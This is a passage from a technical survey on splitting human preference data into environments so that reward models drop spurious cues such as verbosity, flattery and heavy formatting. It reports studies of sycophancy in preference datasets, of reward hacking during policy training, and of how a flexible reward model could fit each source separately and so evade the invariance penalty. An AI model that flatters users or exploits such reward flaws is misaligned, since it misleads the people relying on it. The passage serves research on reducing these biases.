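| Agreement with the user | 580 | over 1,000 |
| Factual correctness | 430 | never (equal rates) |

With MultiPref and Arena, a $\lambda$ between 110 and 430 would remove the four style traits and keep factual correctness. Agreement with the user would also remain, because few pairs differ in it. With MultiPref and PRISM, correctness is not at risk of removal, but the other gaps are smaller, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 300 to remove verbosity. Grunenwald and colleagues used a default $\lambda$ of 100 in their text experiments.

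The figures for correctness are the least reliable. Findeis and colleagues checked the AI annotator against labels that two of the researchers gave to 101 Arena comparisons. When the AI and the researchers both saw a difference, they chose the same response 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. Correctness also has low relevance, which raises its threshold. If one response were more correct in every pair, with the same agreement rates, the threshold for MultiPref and Arena would fall from 430 to about 70. A developer would then have to choose $\lambda$ between 56 and 70 to drop verbosity and keep quality.

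### Noise that weakens every cue

Most of the agreement rates are closer to 50% in the Arena data than in MultiPref. Careless or automated votes could explain part of the difference. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) warn in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that preference data can contain spam, bot-generated responses and inconsistent judgments. One of their training sets consists of 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

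If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips at random, $\kappa$ is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$ for every trait. Flipping about 16% of the MultiPref labels would lower the agreement rate for factual correctness from 75.5% to 67.5%, the same as in Arena. It would also lower the rate for verbosity from 67.5% to 62.0%. Arena's rate for verbosity is 58.0%, so random label errors could account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points between the two datasets on that trait.

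A split that mainly varies the amount of noise would make the penalty act on quality too, as Choe and colleagues saw with uneven label noise. The developer should therefore look for weights that change relative to one another. The weight on agreement with the user does, since its agreement rate is higher in the noisier dataset. The weight on politeness does too, since its agreement rate falls almost to 50% in the Arena data while the rate for correctness stays well above 50%.

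### When the reward model can recognize the source

Source datasets have another weakness as environments, which the table of weights does not show. The penalty is zero whenever the reward model's margins fit each environment, and a flexible model may fit each one separately. If it can tell from a prompt whether a pair comes from MultiPref or Arena, it can give the more verbose response a margin of 0.73 on MultiPref prompts and 0.32 on Arena prompts, which matches the agreement rate in both. Both gradients are then zero, even though the model still favors verbosity in both datasets.

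This problem is more serious when the sources overlap less. PRISM concentrates on controversial topics, so its prompts are probably easy to recognize. MultiPref takes prompts from several older collections, including Chatbot Arena, so it is a better dataset to pair with the Arena data. A developer can train a small classifier to predict the source from the prompt and the responses. If the classifier is nearly always right, matching the sources on topic and response style before training the reward model would make the penalty harder to evade.

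Reward models appear to learn patterns specific to the dataset they are trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same thing. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, but its accuracy dropped substantially on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. These models learned from a weaker model's labels, so the drop may differ in size with human labels.

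### Preferences that reverse direction

The effects of some attributes differ between datasets in more than size. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analyzed seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without choosing the attributes in advance. For each pair of responses, they turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features, then reduced the difference to about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, based on pairs in which that feature was especially strong.

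A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held fixed. These few features captured about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance.

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets for 12 features. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and in the Arena data but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Reddit and Arena users liked an informal tone, while PRISM annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users also liked critical responses that stress harms and negative consequences, which Community Alignment annotators disliked.

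The other comparison supports the reversal for tone. Based on values from Findeis and colleagues, the more casual response wins 60% of the time in MultiPref and the Arena data but 35% in PRISM.

A reversal is easy to detect, but the penalty adds little when the environments count about equally, because pooled training already cancels most of the effect. Casual language would get a weight of +0.41 if fitted on the Arena data alone and −0.62 on PRISM alone, but pooled training on the two, counted equally, gives it only −0.19. The penalty is more useful for an attribute such as verbosity, which pooled training always rewards because people favor it in every source.

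Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting won more often across the datasets. In Community Alignment, answering directly with practical suggestions raised the win rate by 36 percentage points, and writing in prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points. In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. A developer who considers heavy formatting spurious therefore can't rely on its effect reversing between sources to identify it, only on differences in the size of the effect.

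These results do not show how the effect of length varies, because every estimate holds length fixed. They also exclude prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as most math and coding questions, so they provide little evidence about factual accuracy.

### Attributes a dataset cannot measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences (the ways paired responses differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict which response the annotator chooses). If two responses to a prompt are equally flattering, the choice between them doesn't show whether the annotator likes flattery.

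How a dataset's responses were produced largely determines what it can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, which differ in tone, style and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses meant to express diverse values. These responses differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, but much less in style.

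The penalty does not affect an attribute that differs within pairs in only one source. In the other sources, the attribute contributes nothing to the gradient, so the weight that fits the one source is also optimal for the rest. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that stress environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. One such response suggested renting or buying secondhand to someone who had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event.

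A reward model could learn from this to penalize responses that mention sustainability, even when the user asks about it. Adding HH-RLHF as a second environment would not prevent that if the two responses in its pairs rarely differ in whether they mention sustainability. The developer would need new pairs in which only one response mentions it, using prompts where the topic is relevant.

The relevance values reported by Findeis and colleagues, which give the share of pairs whose responses differ in a given feature, show that coverage is uneven. Responses differ in their use of bold or italic text in 60% of the Arena pairs but 2% of the PRISM pairs, or about 160 conversations. They differ in their use of compliments in 7% to 17% of pairs. Relevance depends only on the responses, so a developer can check it before anyone labels the data.

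### Other figures for length and sycophancy

In MultiPref, one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 58.7% of judgments, and the longer response wins 73% of these (*BA-DPO*, 2026). According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses in HH-RLHF are only slightly longer on average, and length has a modest effect on the choice.

Comparing these results directly would be risky. The 73% is 5.5 points higher than Findeis and colleagues' figure for verbosity in the same dataset, and different definitions probably account for much of the discrepancy. Those 5.5 points are more than half of the gap between MultiPref and the Arena data, so a developer needs to measure every source in the same way.

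*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure of sycophancy to three datasets. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user's claim, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The first three columns of figures show how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The last column shows the agreement rate calculated from those three.

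| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize each dataset by subtracting "less" from "more", which gives 10.6 points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment. The difference between HH-RLHF and Arena comes entirely from the number of ties. When one response is more agreeable, people choose it equally often in both datasets, so using these two as separate environments would not expose agreeableness as a whole. To do that, one of the environments would have to be Community Alignment.

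The results change when the researchers account for whether the user was right. For valid factual claims, the margin in favor of the more agreeable response was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 3.4 in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Arena. This pattern is nearly ideal for invariant learning because the preference for agreeing with users who are right is stable across the datasets, while the preference for agreeing with users who are wrong varies. However, some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points.

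Community Alignment is less suitable by this standard. Its annotators slightly disfavored agreement with invalid moral claims (−2.3 points), but they also had a much weaker preference for agreement with valid factual claims (4.1 points). If this dataset were used as an environment, the penalty could also discourage the reward model from agreeing with users who are right.

Two other studies are less useful for comparing sources. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found more emotional validation and more indirect language in preferred responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. It combines the results for PRISM, UltraFeedback and a set of logged chatbot conversations, with two-thirds of the requests coming from PRISM. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a measure that would work on any dataset. The measure scores each response by how strongly a language model's internal activity points in a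 direction associated with sycophancy, then averages the difference in scores between preferred and rejected responses.

### Different labeling rules

When sources differ in their instructions and annotators, the penalty can remove a preference that a developer wants, such as the preference for refusing harmful requests. In the Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Different prompts could explain some of the contrast, but Movva and colleagues found in Arena examples that users often rejected correct refusals of toxic requests. Arena users vote for whichever answer they like, whereas HH-RLHF used paid crowdworkers. With both datasets as environments, the penalty would push the reward for refusing toward zero, and training a policy on that reward would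 do little to make it refuse harmful requests.

Some preferences are less at risk than others. Factual correctness, for example, has the same measured agreement rate in MultiPref and PRISM, although the two projects recruited different people and covered different topics. A developer can therefore keep the source split for most of the data and handle safety separately, for example by calculating the penalty only on pairs in which neither response refuses. A developer can also correct the labels. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs with the clearest preference against refusing, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its performance on other tasks did not decline.

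## Differences between annotation batches and between prompt domains

A developer who has only one preference dataset can still split it into environments by who labeled the pairs and when, or by what the prompts are about. Many datasets record this information. Splitting one dataset avoids some of the differences between projects, such as separate labeling rules, although a long project can also change its rules.

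### A second recruitment wave

The best evidence that annotation batches leave a trace in a reward model comes from Verhoeven and colleagues. They trained 25 reward models on PRISM and 25 on the English part of Community Alignment, leaving out about a fifth of the annotators each time. Each pair was therefore in the training data for 20 models and absent for five. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is

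$$\text{memorization} = \bar p_{\text{in}} - \bar p_{\text{out}}$$

where $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the annotator's actual choice, and $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ is the same average for models that never saw the pair. If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5. A high score means that the models get the pair right mainly because they have seen it, since what they learned from other people's choices points the wrong way or nowhere.

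The researchers then looked for properties of the pairs and annotators that predict this score. In Community Alignment, annotator traits were the second-strongest predictor, after how clearly people favored the winning response. Most of the effect of annotator traits came from annotators with no education beyond secondary school. The models did much worse on these annotators' choices when those choices were left out of training.

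The less educated annotators did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them came from the second recruitment wave. Less educated recruits from the second wave made up about 13% of all annotators, and those from the first wave made up only 2%. Almost nobody else joined in the second wave, so the data can't separate the effect of education from the effect of the wave.

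There are at least two possible explanations. Second-wave annotators may share a taste that differs from the majority's, such as less patience with long answers, while the prompt doesn't indicate to the reward model which wave an annotator belongs to. Each training set still contained roughly four fifths of the second wave, so a shared taste that the model could recognize should have carried over to the held-out annotators. Alternatively, second-wave annotators may choose less consistently. If the tastes differ, splitting by wave could expose the cue behind the difference. If the second wave is mostly noisier, the split would weaken the quality signal along with everything else.

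Verhoeven and colleagues do not settle this, because they report the effect of length only for each dataset as a whole. Their reward models tended to favor the longer response on unseen pairs, and the models had to memorize pairs in which the shorter one won. No one seems to have published agreement rates for length or flattery by wave.

A developer could easily measure the rate for length. The English data contain about 770 annotators and 45,800 choices, so the second wave accounts for about 100 people and perhaps 6,000 choices. If individual annotators' agreement rates typically lie 10 percentage points from the average, the standard error for a wave of 100 people is about 1 point, small enough to detect a gap of several points. The rate for flattery would be harder to measure because paired responses in this dataset rarely differ in sycophancy.

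The unequal sizes of the waves are another problem. The IRMv1 objective counts both environments equally, so each pair in the smaller second wave would have about seven times the weight of a first-wave pair. If the second-wave labels are noisier, this weighting would increase the effect of their noise on training.

### Collection rounds in HH-RLHF

The known difference between the waves of Community Alignment is the annotators, but much else can change between batches. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected HH-RLHF in three rounds while improving the assistant that wrote the responses.

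| Round | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Share of red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Rejection sampling | The highest-scoring of usually 16 samples, ranked by a reward model trained on the base round | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Online | Policies trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |

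In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other. The preferences from the two tasks would therefore conflict if a developer split the whole dataset by round, so the developer would have to remove the red-teaming comparisons first or treat them separately.

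The workforce changed too. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers picked those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations. They later hired more people through a second platform. Bai and colleagues expect that crowdworker quality improved during the project, which would make response quality a better predictor of the label in later rounds.

Even with the same annotators and instructions, the change in responses between rounds would alter the agreement rates. Suppose annotators give a response 1 point for each standard deviation of quality and 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length, and that quality and length are unrelated in the base round. The longer response then wins 56% of the time and the higher-quality one wins 72%. Now suppose the first reward model gives length 0.6 points instead of 0.3, and the next round compares responses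 that this model scores highly. In the extreme case where the two scores are equal, the longer response must have lower quality. The longer response then wins only 43% of the time, and the higher-quality one wins 57%.

The agreement rate for length has dropped by 13 points even though the annotators' taste has not changed. As in the earlier example with two source datasets, splitting the data by round would not remove length from the reward, because the annotators' own weights (1 and 0.3) fit both rounds. A reward that used only quality would have a penalty, since its best weight is about 1 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The later round helps by correcting the exaggerated weight of 0.6, but pooled training would learn that correction too.

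Real responses would not have exactly equal scores, so the shift would be smaller. Bai and colleagues did find that their reward models became less accurate when both responses scored highly. No published work seems to compare length or flattery across the three rounds.

### Earlier and later turns

A similar change occurs within each PRISM conversation. In the first turn, up to four different language models answer the participant's prompt. In later turns, the participant compares two samples from the same model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates how response features relate to the 1–100 ratings in both cases. The table gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, with the other features held fixed.

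| Feature | First turn, different models | Later turns, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 1.12 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | −0.81 |

The effects of length and relevance both fall by two thirds. The drop for length seems to favor a split by turn, but relevance is a feature most developers would want to keep. Both effects may fall partly because two samples from the same model differ less. The result affects the penalty much as a change in label noise would.

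### One environment per annotator

The finest split by annotator gives each person a separate environment. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differ in how much they reward length. In units adjusted for each person's spread of ratings, the average weight on length is 0.23 and the standard deviation between people is 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, other things equal.

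Length varied more between participants than any of the other 11 features. Relevance to the prompt hardly varied, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.002. This is close to the pattern invariant learning needs, in which an unwanted cue varies and a wanted one doesn't. However, coherence did vary (0.10), and the relevance score only measures how similar the response and prompt are in meaning.

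Splitting PRISM by participant is less promising for flattery. The closest feature, which counts phrases of praise or validation such as "great question," had almost no effect on ratings and did not vary detectably between participants. This count misses subtler flattery, but nothing in these results suggests that the split would reveal a preference for flattery.

The main problem with this split is how little data each person provides. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF doesn't identify its annotators, so the same figure can't be calculated for it. If an annotator chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, the estimated weight on length would be only about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.50 from 19 pairs and 0.27 from 67.

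Such small environments also distort the penalty. If every annotator picks the longer response 70% of the time, there is no real variation between them. But with 19 pairs each, chance alone produces an average penalty of 0.008 per environment, slightly more than the 0.007 produced by a real 10-point departure from the average. The effect is stronger for better predictors. If annotators' choices agree with quality 75% of the time, chance produces a penalty of 0.012, so the noise would push the reward model away from quality even more than from length.

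A developer can correct the bias by splitting each annotator's pairs in half, calculating the gradient on each half, and multiplying the two results instead of squaring one gradient. The random errors then cancel on average, but each estimate is still very noisy.

Grouping annotators gives larger environments, but the groups have to differ in the taste in question. If a developer divided PRISM's 1,396 participants into two random halves, their average weights on length would typically differ by about 0.01. If the developer divided them perfectly by their true taste for length, the averages would be 0.09 and 0.37.

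Nobody knows those true tastes, and estimates from a few conversations are poor. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight on length from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.02. The correlation was only 0.04 in simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount. Sorting participants with half of their conversations and training on the other half would therefore give groups with average weights of about 0.20 and 0.26. Sorting and training on the same conversations would widen the gap, but it would also split the data by outcome, with the risk to quality described earlier.

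People's requests are a better guide to how much they reward length. After each conversation, participants could comment on the responses, and some asked for shorter or longer ones. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. Their estimate implies that someone who did so in all their other conversations would have practically no preference for length. The link also appeared when they used only comments from earlier conversations, which can't be a result of the choice they help predict.

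The group would be small. The researchers detected a request for shorter answers from 7% of participants, or about 100 people who made roughly 2,000 comparisons in total. The detection rules missed most such requests, so a more careful reading of the comments would find more.

Demographic groups look less useful. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience with AI to a model that predicts choices in PRISM, its accuracy on held-out conversations fell by 0.55 percentage points. Community Alignment may be a better dataset for annotator splits because it has more comparisons per person. Movva and colleagues predicted held-out choices in that dataset better when they learned separate weights for each annotator on a few subjective features than when they used the same weights for everyone.

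### Length in different domains

Several datasets suggest that the effect of length depends on the prompt, though few researchers have measured it by domain within one dataset. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from language models with web search and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with length as one of the predictors. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 for factual lookups, which make up about a fifth of the prompts.

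These figures imply a coefficient of about 0.38 for the remaining prompts. A response that is one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of the time for lookups and 59% for everything else. If these two environments are weighted equally, dropping length becomes worthwhile once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 170. The gap between lookups and the remaining prompts is wider than the gap between MultiPref and PRISM for verbosity, but narrower than the one between MultiPref and the Arena data.

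This is uncertain because the coefficients measure length in standard deviations, not words. Answers to lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis and 423 for creative writing. If a standard deviation is fewer words for lookups, the effect per word may differ much less than the coefficients do. The longer answer still won more often in both groups.

Length coefficients span a similar range across platforms. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to scientific questions, reports a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.27 for Vision Arena. These platforms differ in their users and models as well as their subjects, so comparing them is closer to comparing source datasets than prompt domains.

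The most useful contrast between the two platforms concerns citations. In Search Arena, users favored responses with more citations that supported the claims (a coefficient of 0.285), but also responses with more irrelevant citations (0.273). In *SciArena*, supporting citations still helped (0.155), but irrelevant ones counted against a response. Because only the unwanted cue changes direction, training a reward model with both platforms as environments should discourage it from rewarding irrelevant citations, if it can distinguish them from supporting ones.

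PRISM allows a comparison within one project because its participants held three types of conversation: those with no set subject, those about the participant's values, and those about a controversial topic. Chen and colleagues report how the effects change between types. The levels below are approximate, calculated from those changes and the overall averages.

| Feature | No set subject | Values | Controversial topic |
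|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The effect of length rises by about a third from the first type to the last, while the effect of relevance falls by about as much. A penalty strong enough to remove the effect of length would probably weaken the effect of relevance too. The use of lists and headings, which a developer might also want to remove, does not change by more than chance would explain.

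A cue can be misleading throughout a domain, as medical prompts show. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical cases tended to be longer even when they were no safer. Preference was also negatively associated with safety for both short and long case descriptions. Splitting medical prompts by case length would therefore leave this negative association largely unchanged.

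Other datasets have domain labels that remain unused. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its pairs from subreddits, which are Reddit forums on single subjects, but Movva and colleagues analyze it as a single dataset. There seem to be no published agreement rates for length or flattery by subreddit, or by prompt category in Chatbot Arena. The closest thing to a comparison of domains for flattery is the earlier comparison between factual and moral claims.

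### Tutorials and factual answers

Even a large difference between domains may not mean that a cue is spurious. Suppose half the prompts ask for tutorials and half ask for a single fact. In the tutorials, the longer response wins 80% of the time because it explains steps that the shorter one skips. In the factual answers, it wins 50% of the time because the extra words are padding. Dropping length then becomes worthwhile once $\lambda$ exceeds about 5, a far lower threshold than for any of the real splits.

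This does little harm if the reward model can recognize missing steps directly, because it can then reward completeness in both domains and ignore word count. If the model instead relies on length as a rough measure of completeness, it loses its only means of telling a full tutorial from an incomplete one. Its accuracy on tutorials falls from 80% to 50%, and it no longer rewards a policy for including the missing steps.

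Some evidence suggests that people's needs do change in this way. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of length rises with prompt length, by 1.38 rating points per standard deviation. A long prompt often contains several requests, so a good answer has to be longer. *EXACT* (2026) gives examples in which the same user prefers detailed answers on one topic and concise ones on another.

As with source datasets, a flexible reward model can avoid the penalty by learning a separate margin for each domain. That is correct in this example, since length matters for tutorials and not for factual prompts. But if annotators favored padding in both domains, and more strongly in one, the reward model would still reward padding in both.

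Matching prompts across environments helps when the environments are source datasets, but it isn't possible when they are prompt domains, because the prompt defines the domain. Annotation batches are better in this respect. In Community Alignment, for example, the less educated annotators wrote about much the same topics as everyone else, so it would be harder for a reward model to learn a separate rule for them.

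A domain split would be easier to interpret if length were measured relative to what the prompt calls for. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* define verbosity this way, so two responses of equal length can receive different ratings. For example, 400 words may be a normal length for a tutorial but is verbose for an answer about the capital of France. If annotators choose the response with more excess length 65% of the time in one domain and 50% in another, that difference is much more likely to reflect a spurious cue than the same difference would be if length were measured by word count.

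Developers can also test padding directly by lengthening 200 tutorials and 200 factual answers without adding information, then asking people to choose between the original and padded version of each. The standard error of the preference rate in each domain would be at most 3.5 percentage points. If people reject the padding in both domains, the original difference came from useful content, and the penalty should not remove it.

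### Shared reasons in different proportions

The tutorial example assumes that everyone wants a complete answer and that domains differ only in how much text that takes. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) provides some support for this. GPT-4o suggested reasons why users preferred the winning response in 18,319 single-turn English conversations from Chatbot Arena. The paper groups the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories, 21 of which cover more than 89% of the original reasons.

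Fifty people checked the reasons by looking at pairs of responses and picking explanations for the recorded choice. More than 70% of the time, they selected the reason GPT-4o had given, and they selected "other" about 8% of the time. Within each topic, they also picked reasons from the matching category more often than random reasons from the same topic. The categories are therefore useful across topics as well as for the whole dataset.

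How often each category appears depends heavily on the topic. Thoroughness is most common as a reason in politics and in agriculture and food, while conciseness is most common in general knowledge and sports. Humor and engagement almost never appear in conversations about computer science but matter much more in the arts and humanities. The same category can also mean different things in different topics, as in computer science, where conciseness often refers to compact code.

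These figures count reasons, so they don't give an agreement rate. Thoroughness explains 39% of the choices and conciseness 15%. If the longer response had won whenever the reason was thoroughness, and the shorter one whenever it was conciseness, the longer one would have won 72% of those comparisons. Findeis and colleagues measured only 58% for verbosity in their Arena data. The counts also leave out how often a more thorough response lost, which a developer would need to know to estimate the link between thoroughness and the label in each topic.

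If the reasons are broadly shared but their importance varies, a split by topic will make many legitimate preferences look unstable, such as a preference for humor, which helps in a poem and not in a bug report. It is therefore safer to compare annotators on prompts from the same topic. In Community Alignment, at least 10 people chose among the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. On prompts that both recruitment waves judged, any difference in how often they chose the longer response would have to come from the annotators or chance, since the task and the text are identical.

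## Tests in reward learning

Agreement rates can suggest that a split would work, but only training can confirm that the resulting reward model relies less on length or flattery. The few studies that have used environments or groups to learn a reward or a policy grouped demonstrations by expert, answers by the amount of reward they earn, or text by domain. Other methods use no environments and instead measure the spurious attribute or try to separate it inside the model.

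### Experts as environments

The closest parallel to a split by annotator comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task rather than from preference pairs. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats demonstrations by different experts as different environments. It assumes that all the experts do the task nearly optimally but have personal preferences, such as a favorite route. Pooling the demonstrations may produce a learned reward that favors the most common route instead of the goal.

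For large problems, a classifier learns to tell the experts' steps from those of a policy still in training, and its score becomes the reward. Like reward models, the classifier uses a logistic loss, so the IRMv1 penalty carries over directly.

Their first test was a small grid in which an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. The demonstrations followed three routes, one of them far more often than the others. The learned reward overfitted the demonstrations without the penalty, but with it the reward reflected the different routes and gave a clearer signal toward the goal.

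They then learned rewards for simulated robots, changed the robots' physical properties, and trained new policies from scratch on those rewards. The table gives the true reward that policies for four of the robots earned after the robots' body mass changed. The smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes in the learned reward and does not use environments.

| Simulated robot | Pooled training | Pooled training with smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
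|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

For the first three robots, the smoothness penalty accounted for most or all of the improvement over pooled training, and variation between runs could explain the remaining differences. With another learning algorithm, the invariance penalty had a clearer advantage on Walker2D (2,520 against 917). Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each robot, and they consider this need for tuning the main obstacle to using the method.

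The robot experiments are only a rough guide to learning from annotators. The researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, so the variation did not reflect differences in taste. Each demonstration also contains many steps to learn from, whereas a typical annotator contributes few comparisons.

### Groups inferred while training a policy

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer groups during reinforcement learning. They train the reward model on pooled data in the ordinary way and use the groups only to train the policy, so the study doesn't test whether grouping makes a reward model less biased.

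Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward an answer will earn. Zheng and colleagues added a classifier to the critic's final layer that assigns each answer to one of two groups. The classifier learns to make the groups' average rewards as different as possible, while the policy learns to maximize

$$\bar R - \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward over all answers, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the averages in the two groups, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two networks take turns updating. Like EIIL, the method looks for the split that most violates its constraint, but these groups differ in reward and not in how an attribute relates to human choices. In one group, reward rose quickly and erratically during training. In the other, it rose slowly and steadily.

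The method also keeps the policy closer to its starting point on answers in the high-reward group, which is meant to prevent reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answer 29.5% of the time and a standard policy's answer 6.7% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. For human judges, the figures were 28.5% and 10.8%. Without the group penalty, the GPT-4 figures were 23.4% and 19.5%, so the penalty accounted for much of the improvement.

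These win rates do not show whether the policy became less verbose or less flattering, and the penalty gives little reason to expect that it did. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 extra points for flattery, and the policy starts to flatter in every answer. Both group averages rise by 0.5, so the variance stays the same.

The penalty can also favor lower rewards. If two groups of equal size average 3 points and 1 point and $\eta$ is 1, the objective is 1. Lowering the first group's average to 2 raises the objective to 1.25. This change would help if the extra point came from reward hacking, but would do harm if it reflected better answers.

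### A labeled domain and an unlabeled one

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses domains that differ in the text itself, such as English and Korean posts, or short argument fragments and full essays. Its method, DIAL, needs preference labels from the source domain but only unlabeled responses from the target domain.

One output of the network learns to score responses from the source pairs, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second output estimates how far apart the two domains are in the network's internal representation, and the network adjusts that representation to bring them closer together. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other. If $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change and $W$ is this distance, Wu and Choudhury prove that

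$$\text{error in target} \le \text{error in source} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

The bound assumes that the true reward is the same in both domains. DIAL therefore addresses differences in the text, but it can't detect a change in how length relates to the label because the target domain has no labels.

In tests that transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. With ten labeled examples from a safety dataset, it raised accuracy on the rest of that dataset from 84.5% to 92.0%. The language tests used three subreddits from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but Wu and Choudhury ran the tests on each subreddit separately instead of using the subreddits as environments.

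The test of spurious rewards was an odd-one-out task with five kinds of food. Each example has four items of one kind and one of another, which is the correct choice. If every training example has four fruits, a model can always be right by choosing the item that isn't a fruit. On other kinds of food, the reward model trained only on the source category often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, probably because it had learned to choose whatever wasn't in that category. DIAL chose correctly much more often, although it had seen no labels for the other foods.

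With labels in both domains, an ordinary split would expose this rule, because the item that is not a fruit always wins in pairs from fruit examples and always loses in pairs from vegetable examples where the odd item is a fruit. But a flexible model could learn "not a fruit" for fruit examples and "not a vegetable" for vegetable examples. That combination has zero penalty because it is right in both environments, yet it is useless for desserts. The same problem can arise with reward models that can recognize the source dataset.

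Wu and Choudhury give a counterexample to their own method. If the source examples have a vegetable among fruits and the target examples have a fruit among vegetables, the network could align the two domains by matching fruits with vegetables and still learn "not a fruit." They recommend more diverse target data.

DIAL can also treat a policy's latest answers as the target domain. In a test with prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, Wu and Choudhury used these answers to update the reward model after each round of policy training. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. A recorded split can't provide such an environment, because the answers don't exist yet when the annotators label the data.

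### Penalties on a measured attribute

A developer who can measure an attribute doesn't need its agreement rate to vary. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by an attribute such as length and penalize differences in the distribution of scores between bins. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \lambda\sum_{b,\,b'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_b, P_{b'})$$

where $P_b$ is the distribution of scores in bin $b$ and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are. The bins resemble environments, but they contain single responses, so the two responses in a preference pair can fall into different bins.

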